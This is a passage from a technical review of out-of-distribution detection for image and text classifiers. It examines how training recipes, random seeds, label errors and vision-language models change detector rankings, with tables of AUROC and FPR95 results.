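The large correlational studies can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because they too rely on public checkpoints that differ in many ways. Galil and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing pairs of networks that differed in only one aspect of training. ImageNet-21K pretraining improved detection, as did distillation, in which a network is trained to reproduce another network's outputs. Both methods can also raise accuracy, so they may account for part of the correlation between accuracy and detection. The OOD classes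 also came from ImageNet-21K, which gave networks pretrained on it an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

These findings may also not hold for other detectors. Vaze and colleagues mainly used MSP, the maximum logit and a method that requires special training, and Galil and colleagues used only scores based on the network's outputs. With Mahalanobis distance, the SwinV2 discussed earlier accepted far more OOD images than a ViT that was 2.6 points less accurate.

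Krumpl and colleagues ran two experiments that changed accuracy while keeping the architecture fixed, with different results. When they trained a ResNet-18 on fewer almond images, accuracy and detection declined together, most sharply for other foods and non-food objects. But a shortage of data could harm both without one causing the other. When they varied the training recipe of a ResNet-50, the results contradicted the assumption that higher accuracy means better detection.

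A fuller test would train several architectures at several widths on the same data and with the same training recipes, using several seeds for each combination. Any pretraining data would have to exclude the OOD classes. Researchers could then compare networks with equal accuracy but different widths to measure the effect of capacity, and networks with equal width but different accuracies to measure the effect of accuracy. They would need to analyze each detector separately, because averaging across detectors could hide opposite effects like those on the wide ViT.

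Testing four architectures at four widths, with three recipes and five seeds, would require 240 training runs, which is manageable on CIFAR-10 but would take a lot of compute on ImageNet. Using the same recipes for every architecture would not make the comparison completely fair. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained their transformers from scratch on only 50,000 images, and they attribute the transformers' low accuracy partly to the lack of pretraining. Researchers would therefore also need to tune the recipe for each architecture and report the results with and without that tuning.

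## Does the training recipe change the ranking when the architecture is fixed?

Yes, the same detectors can rank very differently on two ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet photographs with different recipes. In one comparison of four detectors, KNN has the lowest AUROC with the older of PyTorch's two standard sets of weights and the highest with the newer set. The newer recipe makes the network more accurate, but it also changes the features and logits that the detectors use.

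### Fifty-six versions of one network

The largest test of this effect is *One Model, Many Behaviors*, from January 2026. Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 public ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet-1K and none optimized for OOD detection, and ran 21 detectors on each. They used eight OOD sets in four categories. The near and far categories come from OpenOOD. The "extreme" category contains handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" category is NINCO's unit tests.

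A detector's default settings usually suit the standard recipe, so the team retuned them for each network. For example, they tried six clipping percentiles for ReAct, from the 70th to the 99th. They tuned on held-out OOD images, so the results may overstate how well detectors with tunable settings perform.

Most of the networks belong to four families:

- Adversarial training (15 networks) slightly alters each training image in a way that increases the network's error, then trains on the altered image. A limit on the size of the change sets the strength.
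- Augmentation (22 networks) makes the training images more varied. AugMix and AutoAugment apply ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so the target might be 60% dog and 40% cat. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
- Contrastive and self-supervised pretraining (7 networks) first trains the encoder, usually without labels, for example to give similar features to different views of one image. The developers then train a linear head with labels.
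- Improved recipes (10 networks) combine longer training with stronger augmentation and regularization. PyTorch's newer recipe, TorchVision 2, uses MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and a running average of the weights.

The other two are the baseline, with the original ResNet recipe, and a network whose spatial filters stay frozen at random values.

The collection is a little less varied than it looks from these numbers. One "adversarial" network was trained with an adversarial strength of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Two of the augmentation networks have identical accuracy and calibration error and almost identical detection results, so they may be the same weights under two names.

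### Higher accuracy, often worse detection

The next table shows ten of the 56 networks. AUROC and FPR95 are percentages averaged over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. The A1, A1h, A3 and D recipes come from the timm library.

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| Baseline | 76.2 | 89.1 | 42.1 |
| timm A3 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 72.6 |
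| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 | 52.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 | 58.9 |
| timm D | 80.0 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| timm A1 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 57.9 |
| timm A1h | 80.2 | 75.7 | 69.1 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 62.9 |

Only AugMix and AutoAugment have a higher average AUROC than the baseline. Eight of the 56 networks have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, yet their average AUROCs range from 79.0% to 89.7%. The A1 and A1h networks differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and 9 points in AUROC.

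Krumpl and colleagues describe an overall pattern in which AUROC rises and then falls as accuracy increases. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19%, −0.082 from there on, and 0.04 over all the networks.

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak, but it was calculated from individual results, which vary a lot between detectors and OOD sets. Averaging each network's results first gives a correlation of −0.58 across the 27 networks at or above the baseline's accuracy. More accurate networks in this range therefore tend to do worse on average, but a network's accuracy barely helps predict how a particular detector will do on a particular kind of OOD image.

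Neither the rise nor the fall shows the effect of accuracy alone. The rise comes almost entirely from adversarial training, which lowers both accuracy and detection as it gets stronger. Within the other three families, the team found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC. The fall mostly reflects the difference between mild augmentation, which barely affects detection, and the heavily regularized recipes at the top of the accuracy range.

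The pattern also varies between detectors. In the lower range, AUROC rises steeply with accuracy for MSP and for GEN, which measures how far the probabilities are from certainty, but only modestly for KNN. In the upper range, AUROC falls clearly for SCALE and ReAct, hardly at all for GEN and GRAM, and not at all for KLM, which compares the probabilities with a typical pattern for each class.

Good calibration does not prevent the loss either. The timm D network is 80.0% accurate, and its probabilities are off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. Its average AUROC is still 5.6 points lower than the baseline's. Across all networks, detectors and OOD categories, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC is only −0.17.

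Yun and colleagues introduced CutMix in 2019 and reported that, unlike earlier augmentation methods, it improved OOD detection. In the 2026 comparison, the CutMix network is 9 points below the baseline, so the benefit did not carry over to ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a wider set of detectors.

### How much depends on the pairing?

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of results among the factors behind it. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 90% on network A and 70% on network B, while another has 80% on both. Each detector averages 80%, so the choice of detector explains nothing by itself. Network A averages 85% and network B 75%. If only these averages mattered, both detectors would reach 85% on A and 75% on B, but every result is 5 points away from that prediction. The network explains half of the variance, and the interaction between network and detector explains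 the other half.

Krumpl and colleagues applied the same method to three factors: the network, the detector and the OOD category.

| Source of variation in AUROC | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Pairing of detector and OOD category | 5.30 |
| Pairing of network and OOD category | 3.39 |
| Combination of all three | 8.66 |
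| Unexplained | 10.62 |

The pairing of network and detector accounts for 21% of the variance, more than the network and the detector separately account for combined. Some of this could be random scatter, because there are 1,176 pairings to fit. But the F-value, which compares an effect with what scatter alone would produce, is 8.47, so scatter would account for only about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. The combination of all three factors accounts for 8.66% of the variance, but its F-value is only 1.16, so most of that share could be scatter.

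The shares depend on which images and networks are tested. All detectors do fairly badly on near-OOD images, which hides differences between pairings. Leaving out these images raises the pairing's share to about a third (the paper gives both 33.4% and 33.9%), while leaving out far-OOD images lowers it to 16.5%. A collection with fewer unusual networks could also change the shares.

An interaction also does not have to change the ranking. If one detector leads another by 20 points on the first network and by 2 on the second, the size of the lead depends on the network, but the order stays the same. Mean ranks give more direct evidence about order.

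### Specialists and generalists

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). A detector that ranked first on every network would have a mean rank of 1, so other detectors often beat SCALE.

The paper ranks NNGuide second in one sentence and GRAM second in another. GRAM's mean rank is 6.54, with an interval from 5.84 to 7.24 that overlaps SCALE's. ASH also ranks near the top, as does fDBD, which measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes. MSP is among the lower-ranked detectors.

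The team distinguishes specialists from generalists. Specialists such as SCALE and ReAct are at or near their best on the baseline network and can be mediocre on others. Their rules depend on patterns in feature magnitudes, and newer training recipes change those patterns. Generalists lose less when the recipe changes. On average, GRAM's AUROC is 1.74% (±3.24) below its baseline result, and fDBD's is 2.17% (±2.38) below.

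SCALE can be a specialist and still have the best mean rank because ranks don't measure the size of a failure. Dropping five places has the same effect on the mean rank whether AUROC falls by 2 points or by 30. An operator who can't test the detector on OOD images might still prefer GRAM because its AUROC drops are smaller.

GRAM did surprisingly well, given that it ranked second to last of the ten detectors in the OpenOOD results for ResNet-50 shown earlier. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which uses layers throughout the network, as the original method does. Their benchmark also includes digits and synthetic patterns, which are often easier to recognize from early layers. Both differences probably helped GRAM.

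Krumpl and colleagues also tested four base-size ViTs, each trained on ImageNet-1K with a different recipe. The ViTs were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection on average. KNN, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM still performed fairly well, while the methods that edit activations got much worse. Four networks are too few to measure how strongly detector and recipe interact on a ViT, but the decline of the activation-editing methods agrees with the failures of activation shaping on other transformers.

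### What newer recipes do to the features

To look for a cause, the team compared the penultimate-layer features of four of the ResNet-50s. In the next table, feature length and effective dimensions are relative to the baseline. The last two columns give FPR95 in percent with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

| Recipe | Feature length | Effective dimensions | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
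| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 0.76 | 0.76 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 0.48 | 0.86 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 0.34 | 2.04 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

The number of effective dimensions measures how evenly the variation spreads over directions. Two directions with variances of 4 and 0 count as one dimension, and two with variances of 2 each count as two.

The feature vectors get shorter with each recipe. Under TorchVision 2, their total variance is about a quarter of the baseline's, and roughly a hundred times as many feature values are close to zero. The remaining variation is spread over about twice as many effective dimensions as in the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues describe the features as progressively more compressed, which is true of their size but not of the number of directions in which they vary.

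The distributions of the maximum logit become narrower and overlap more between familiar and unfamiliar images, which explains why its FPR95 rises.

ReAct's clipping relies on the regular feature values that ImageNet photographs produce under the standard recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found that this pattern changes progressively under MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. ReAct still has a much lower FPR95 than the maximum logit on the MixUp and CutMix networks, and does worse only on the TorchVision 2 network. Much of ReAct's decline on the MixUp and CutMix networks probably comes from the poorer logits, which it also uses.

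These changes are a likely reason ReAct ranked much lower with timm's ResNet-50 weights than with PyTorch's in the earlier comparisons, since timm's recipes regularize more heavily.

### Which ingredients cause the damage?

Comparing complete training recipes can't show the effect of each component. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, started from PyTorch's older recipe and added components of the newer one separately, each time training a ResNet-18 on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

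MixUp raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9% but lowered the maximum logit's AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0%. Label smoothing also lowered this AUROC substantially. Erasing random parts of the images, applying random edits, training for longer, averaging the weights and adjusting weight decay all had little effect. With KNN as the detector, none of the ingredients changed AUROC by more than about a point.

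MixUp and label smoothing both change the target labels. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit i is

pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is the target for class i. With an ordinary target of 1, training keeps raising the correct logit, because its probability never quite reaches 1. Label smoothing with strength β and C classes lowers the target to 1 − β + β/C, which is 0.9001 for β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes. Once the probability exceeds 0.9001, training pushes the logit back down. The blended targets of MixUp also limit how high the largest logit can go.

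Smaller logits don't hurt OOD detection if the order of the images stays the same. Suppose an ID image has a maximum logit of 20 and an OOD image 15. If both shrink by 30%, to 14 and 10.5, the ID image still scores higher. If the ID logit shrinks by 40% and the OOD logit by only 10%, they become 12 and 13.5, and the order reverses. Xiong and colleagues found that MixUp and label smoothing shrink the logits of ID images by a larger proportion than those of OOD images.

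They then compared four detectors on PyTorch's two ResNet-50s, both trained on the full ImageNet-1K. They also tested the newer network after retraining only its linear head, without MixUp or label smoothing. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Detector | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |
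| ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

A different detector ranks first in each column. KNN leads on the newer network because its AUROC barely changes, while the AUROCs of the other three fall by 10 to 30 points. Retraining the head puts the maximum logit first and moves NNGuide from third to last. By FPR95, however, KNN is still the best of the four after retraining, so the ranking also depends on the measure.

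Retraining the head fully restores the maximum logit's performance, which suggests that most of its loss came from the head. ASH and NNGuide recover only partly, so changes in the features must also affect them. KNN doesn't use the head, so its results stay the same. Retraining with 10% of the training images already gives a large improvement, and accuracy falls only from 80.9% to 80.3%. However, retraining changes the network's weights, so the resulting detector is no longer purely post-hoc.

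The finding on label smoothing seems to conflict with Vaze and colleagues' results. Their improved recipe included label smoothing and greatly increased MSP's AUROC, but the recipe's other changes could have outweighed any harm from it.

A training recipe designed for both accuracy and detection can improve both. Xiong and colleagues removed label smoothing and modified MixUp so that training also separates the logits of ordinary images from those of blended ones. After they retrained the head as a last step, their ResNet-50 was 77.7% accurate, compared with 76.2% for the older recipe, and the maximum logit's AUROC rose from 83.0% to 84.8%.

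### Do detectors only find the network's mistakes?

More accurate networks should detect OOD images better if misclassified ID images are harder to tell from OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues measured how much harder by splitting ID images into correctly and wrongly classified ones. The table gives AUROC in percent for three detectors, over all networks and OOD categories.

| Detector | Correct ID and wrong ID | Correct ID and OOD | Wrong ID and OOD |
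|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

MSP is good at detecting the network's mistakes, but for the same reason it often flags misclassified familiar images as OOD. GRAM separates correctly classified and misclassified familiar images from OOD images equally well. But it detects mistakes no better than chance, so it would be a poor choice for an operator who also wants warnings about misclassified images.

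According to the formula in the previous section, an extra 5 points of accuracy would add about 1.2 points to MSP's AUROC and nothing to GRAM's if the network were otherwise unchanged. That gain is too small to offset the loss in AUROC caused by recipes such as TorchVision 2.

On networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the detectors separate misclassified images from OOD images about as well as they separate correctly classified ones, without the usual gap. This holds even for detectors that rely on confidence. Detection can still be poor without this gap, as it is with the maximum logit on both networks.

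### Errors in the training labels

The quality of the training labels can also change the results. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 small classifiers on clean and faulty labels and ran 20 detectors on each. They used a ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer, with three seeds and two checkpoints per run. Some of the faulty labels were real mistakes by human annotators, and others were artificial errors at the same rate.

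The next table shows AUROC in percent for five of the detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The wrong labels here are real human errors.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| ViM | 95.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 |
| Maximum logit | 91.3 | 84.8 | 83.5 |

Label errors change the order of the leading detectors here. Mahalanobis distance is first with clean labels but falls behind ViM, GRAM and KNN when 9% of the labels are wrong. The maximum logit is last of the five in every column.

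The type of label error also affects detectors differently. When 9% of the labels are wrong at random instead of through human error, Mahalanobis distance reaches 93.0%, about 5 points more than with human errors, while the maximum logit reaches 81.6%, about 3 points less. An experiment with only artificial errors would make Mahalanobis distance look more robust than it is with these human labels.

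Humblot-Renaux and colleagues concluded that most detectors are poor at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues are less pessimistic, because all 21 detectors did significantly better than guessing at this task on their baseline ResNet-50. The two results don't contradict each other, because the earlier study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used smaller networks, most of them trained on faulty labels, and also varied the architecture and the ID dataset.

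## How much do results move with the random seed or checkpoint alone?

Retraining a network with a different random seed usually changes its accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, but it can change a detector's AUROC by several points, and in one experiment it changed it by 50. A difference between two architectures or training recipes is therefore convincing only if it is larger than this variation or recurs on several networks.

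### Why equal accuracy leaves room for different features

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In training, it sets the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, and their random crops and flips. Runs on graphics processors can differ even with the same seed, according to *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in graphs.

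The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training images, so it only weakly constrains how the network responds to unfamiliar images. Suppose two networks both give images of class A features near (4, 0) and images of class B features near (0, 4). Both use these features directly as logits and classify the images perfectly. An OOD image might have features (0, 0) in one network and (4, 1) in the other. Its maximum logit is 0 in the first network and 4 in the second, and its distance from the nearest class mean is about 4 in the first and 1 in the second. A detector based on either score would probably reject the image on the first network and accept it on the second.

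Feature-based detectors can also depend on feature directions that the loss does not directly constrain. The logit gradient p − y from the previous section reaches the features h only through the linear head, as Wᵀ(p − y), so it has no component along directions that don't affect the logits. A ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10 has 2,048 features and 10 logits, so at any point in training the loss gradient with respect to h is zero along at least 2,038 independent directions.

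If this account is right, results should vary more between seeds the further the test data are from the training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this pattern in probes, small models that estimate a language model's uncertainty from its internal features. The overall decline in performance, however, was similar for every seed.

### Ten copies of one classifier

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed, and ran seven detectors on each trained network. Two detectors are versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely the training images surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. The table gives each detector's mean AUROC in percent, the gap between its best and worst seeds, and the ranks it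 reached.

| Detector | House numbers, mean | Gap | Ranks | CIFAR-100, mean | Gap | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 3.3 | 1–3 | 85.9 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4 | 4.8 | 1–5 | 87.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Energy | 84.3 | 4.8 | 2–6 | 87.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| LOF (Euclidean) | 83.0 | 27.8 | 1–4 | 60.2 | 13.1 | 4–6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 | 23.0 | 4–7 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 4–6 |
| KNN | 76.8 | 50.0 | 1–7 | 64.3 | 24.1 | 4–7 |
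| LOF (cosine) | 70.8 | 22.4 | 6–7 | 57.8 | 9.1 | 4–7 |

Accuracy varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. But on house numbers, KNN was the best of the seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another. Its AUROC differed by slightly more than 50 points between those seeds, so the lower value must have been below random guessing. FPR95 was no steadier than AUROC, varying by 50 points on house numbers even for Euclidean LOF, which usually ranked first by that measure.

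Szyc and colleagues conclude that a researcher could obtain almost any order of detectors by choosing the seed. The right half of the table doesn't support so strong a claim. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy, the maximum logit and MSP took the first three places in the same order on all ten networks. Energy led the maximum logit by an average of only 0.03 points, far less than the 0.42-point standard deviation of either score. The lead could survive because the two detectors improve and decline together. If two detectors have the same standard deviation s across seeds and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

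s√(2(1 − ρ))

which is close to zero when ρ is close to 1. The noise in a comparison can therefore be much smaller than the noise in each result.

The 50-point gap may also be unusually large. In another experiment with nominally the same architecture, the team pooled the training and test images and randomly re-split them ten times. The ResNets then averaged 94.4% accuracy instead of 92.7%, and KNN's gap on house numbers was 11.7 points. KNN's mean AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 82.1%, compared with 64.3% in the seed experiment. The networks in the seed experiment therefore seem to have had poor features.

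The choice of test images matters much less. Across 100 random draws of 10,000 OOD images, AUROC varied by about one point and the ranking hardly changed. The epoch at which training stops can matter more. With house numbers as the OOD set, AUROC fluctuated from epoch to epoch after accuracy had levelled off, and some detectors changed rank, but with the other CIFAR set the ranking stayed the same.

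### Three networks called "ResNet"

ImageNet architectures need changes before they can process CIFAR's small images, and programmers make them differently. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, which reached accuracies of 94.5%, 93.6% and 92.9%. In the same order, their AUROCs for detecting house numbers were 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1% with the maximum logit, and 92.5%, 93.6% and 88.9% with KNN. KNN ranked first on two of the versions and cosine LOF on the third.

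Each version appears to have been trained only once, so some of the differences between versions may come from the seed. The maximum logit's 19-point range is about four times its gap across the ten seeds in the seed experiment, so the implementation probably matters for that detector. KNN's range of less than 5 points is well within what a change of seed can produce. The change of winner is therefore weak evidence that architecture has an effect.

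### Winning a five-trial comparison by luck

Repeating an experiment a few times is often not enough. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) studied open-set tests, which hold out some of a dataset's classes as unknowns. Researchers commonly average the results over up to five random splits into known and unknown classes.

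One team ran 1,000 trials per detector with a ResNet-18 on colour-image datasets. They then drew five results at random for each detector, counted the detector with the highest average as the winner, and repeated this 10,000 times. ODIN was usually the most likely to win, but OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the network's outputs, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, also won a substantial share of the draws. In the 1,000 trials, the team found only six pairs of detectors for which five or fewer trials were enough to show a statistically significant difference in AUROC.

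Suppose two detectors have true average AUROCs of 81% and 80%, and each result has a standard deviation of 4 points. With five independent trials per detector, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(2 × 16/5), or about 2.5 points. The worse detector then has the higher average about 35% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 87 trials per detector.

In these trials the seed changed the choice of classes as well as the training, so the results don't isolate the effect of retraining. A smaller test with handwritten digits isolated it by keeping the classes fixed across 100 training seeds, and MSP's AUROC still varied considerably. The comparisons between detectors also drew each detector's trials separately. Post-hoc detectors can all run on the same trained networks, which removes the variation they share and should make the winner depend less on chance.

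### Changing only the optimiser

In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) trained small convolutional networks with seven optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. They used five sets of initial weights for each optimiser. The in-distribution data were handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing.

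With clothing as ID data and random noise as OOD data, Mahalanobis distance on the logits had a much better AUROC than MSP after training with the SGD optimiser, but a worse one after training with another optimiser, Adamax. The two networks had accuracies of 97.1% and 95.6%. This comparison seems to use one network per optimiser, so the initial weights could also explain the reversal.

In the repeated runs with digits as ID data and clothing as OOD data, MSP's FPR95 ranged from 7.5% to 16.5% over five networks trained with the same optimiser, Adam. The averages for the seven optimisers ranged only from 7.2% to 11.4%. The difference between the highest and lowest average is about twice its standard error, which chance could easily produce in the largest of 21 pairwise comparisons. The study is therefore better evidence that initial weights matter than that any particular optimiser helps MSP.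 Abdelzad and colleagues looked for statistical patterns in the features that would explain the differences but found none.

### Text classifiers vary too

Detection with text classifiers can be unstable across seeds, even though a new seed usually changes only the fine-tuning of a pretrained language encoder. Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer for text, with eight seeds to sort news into three topics, then tested it on science and technology stories. Classification accuracy was 97.5% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but MSP's AUROC varied by 35.7 points, and its rank among seven detectors ranged from first to last.

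KNN's AUROC varied by 14.8 points, less than half as much. This is a problem for the team's explanation of their image results, that detectors such as KNN and Mahalanobis distance have to model the training data in many dimensions from too few examples. Logit-based detectors don't do this, yet they were less stable on BERT. Fewer constraints on the features allow large variation but don't determine which detector will vary most.

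Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, criticized earlier work on text for ranking detectors on a single model. They fine-tuned BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and its retrained version RoBERTa on four ID datasets with three seeds, and saved checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps.

Longer fine-tuning usually harmed detection, and FPR95 more than AUROC, even though the networks had converged by 3,000 steps and showed no sign of overfitting at 20,000. The exception was Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. The study's own detector, TRUSTED, averages the features from all layers and measures how central the result is among training texts of the predicted class. On RoBERTa, TRUSTED was ahead of Mahalanobis distance at first but behind it after 10,000 steps, so the ranking of the two depended on the checkpoint.

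The gap between detectors also depended on the encoder. Averaged over datasets, seeds and checkpoints, Mahalanobis distance scored 6.3 AUROC points higher than MSP on BERT but only 0.3 points higher on RoBERTa. The published standard deviations, such as 9.8 points for Mahalanobis distance overall, combine all these sources of variation, so they don't measure seed noise alone.

### What the noise means for the larger comparisons

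The large ImageNet comparisons often have only one checkpoint per recipe, so they can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. Stable accuracy across seeds is weak evidence that other results are stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points over 50 seeds. The paper itself measured the share of inputs for which a proof can guarantee that small changes won't alter the prediction, and found a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

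Variation between seeds or checkpoints casts the most doubt on small gaps, such as the 2.3 points between the top six near-OOD detectors on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. The collapse of ASH on vision transformers is much more reliable, because it is very large and several teams found it. Krumpl and colleagues' finding that pairings of network and detector explain 21% of the variance falls in between. Seeds affect detectors differently, so some of that 21% may come from the particular checkpoints used. But seeds are unlikely to explain the regular changes in features that the team found between training recipes.

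### One network, different reference images

Results can vary even without retraining the network, because a detector may have random starting values of its own. This variation can be small. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) found that retraining the network caused about ten times as much variation as restarting its detector.

Many detectors also depend on a finite set of reference images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, kept a pretrained ViT fixed and repeatedly resampled the reference set with replacement. Their detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty that is zero for most inputs.

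Moving a class mean changes this distance only to the extent that the mean moves towards or away from the input. If the reference images of that class have a standard deviation of σ in the input's direction and there are n of them, the standard deviation of the distance is approximately

T = σ/√n

If the score varies roughly as a Gaussian, the chance that the verdict at a fixed threshold t reverses is about

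Φ(−|s − t|/T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 2 and an input lies 0.2 inside the threshold. With 400 reference images in the class, T is 0.1 and the chance of reversal is 2.3%. With 25 images, T is 0.4 and the chance is 31%.

The formula for T, with a term for the penalty, fitted the measured variation well on four datasets. On ImageNet, reducing the reference images from 400 to 50 per class should multiply T by 2.83, and the median increase was 2.73-fold. Lee and Kang measured how much scores move but did not count reversed verdicts. They also resampled only their own detector, so the figures may not hold for KNN or the full Mahalanobis distance.

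Resampling the reference set leaves the network's weights, accuracy and features unchanged. A larger reference set makes the scores steadier, but we can't tell from it how the detector would have ranked if the network had started from another seed.

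## Do rankings transfer between vision-language models?

Detector rankings transfer only partly between vision-language models. In a July 2026 test of three such models, swapping the model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 settings. Changing the in-distribution dataset usually mattered more. The maximum logit, a simple score, had the best average on all three models.

### Detection without a trained classifier

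Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and text into vectors in the same space. To classify images, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a carrot". The predicted class is the one whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The similarities ℓ₁ to ℓ_K for the K classes serve as logits, so this method doesn't require training a linear head, unlike the fine-tuned CLIP classifiers discussed earlier.

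Zero-shot OOD detection uses the same similarities, and the operator supplies only the names of the ID classes. An image is OOD if it belongs to none of these classes, even if CLIP saw many similar images in training.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies a softmax with temperature T to the similarities:

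MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

They usually set T to 1. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) explains that MSP is the same formula at CLIP's default scale, which multiplies the similarities by about 100.

*GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also examines regions of the image. CLIP's vector for a whole photograph mixes everything in it, so a stretcher surrounded by people may match "stretcher" only weakly. GL-MCM computes the same softmax for every region, takes the highest value over all regions and classes, and adds a weighted version of it to the MCM score. On ImageNet with a CLIP ViT, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3%.

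NegLabel, from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), adds about 10,000 words from WordNet, a large lexical database. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, describe how it picks words whose text vectors are unlike those of the ID names. The score is the ID names' share of the total:

NegLabel(x) = Σ_ID exp(ℓᵢ/T) / (Σ_ID exp(ℓᵢ/T) + Σ_neg exp(ℓⱼ/T))

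### Seventeen datasets on one model

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, first kept the model fixed and ran seven detectors on a CLIP ViT with 17 ID datasets. Five of the detectors need no outside word list ("corpus-free") and fit nothing to ID images. Mahalanobis distance needs unlabelled ID images, with CLIP's predictions as class labels, and NegLabel needs WordNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent for five of the datasets. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, EuroSAT contains satellite images of land use, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

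| ID dataset | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 | 77 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT | 98 | 98 | 88 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST | 35 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |

Each of the seven detectors has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of the 17 datasets. NegLabel has the lowest maximum, 89% on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average FPR95, 34.9%, but does almost as badly as energy on ImageNet-1K, which most researchers use to rank detectors.

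NegLabel's failures seem to come from its word list. Its selection procedure picks nearly the same words for every dataset, and the lists overlap the ImageNet list by about 90%. Those words help with the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet's OOD sets, where NegLabel's FPR95 is 13.1 points lower than MCM's, but on MNIST its FPR95 is 38.4 points higher.

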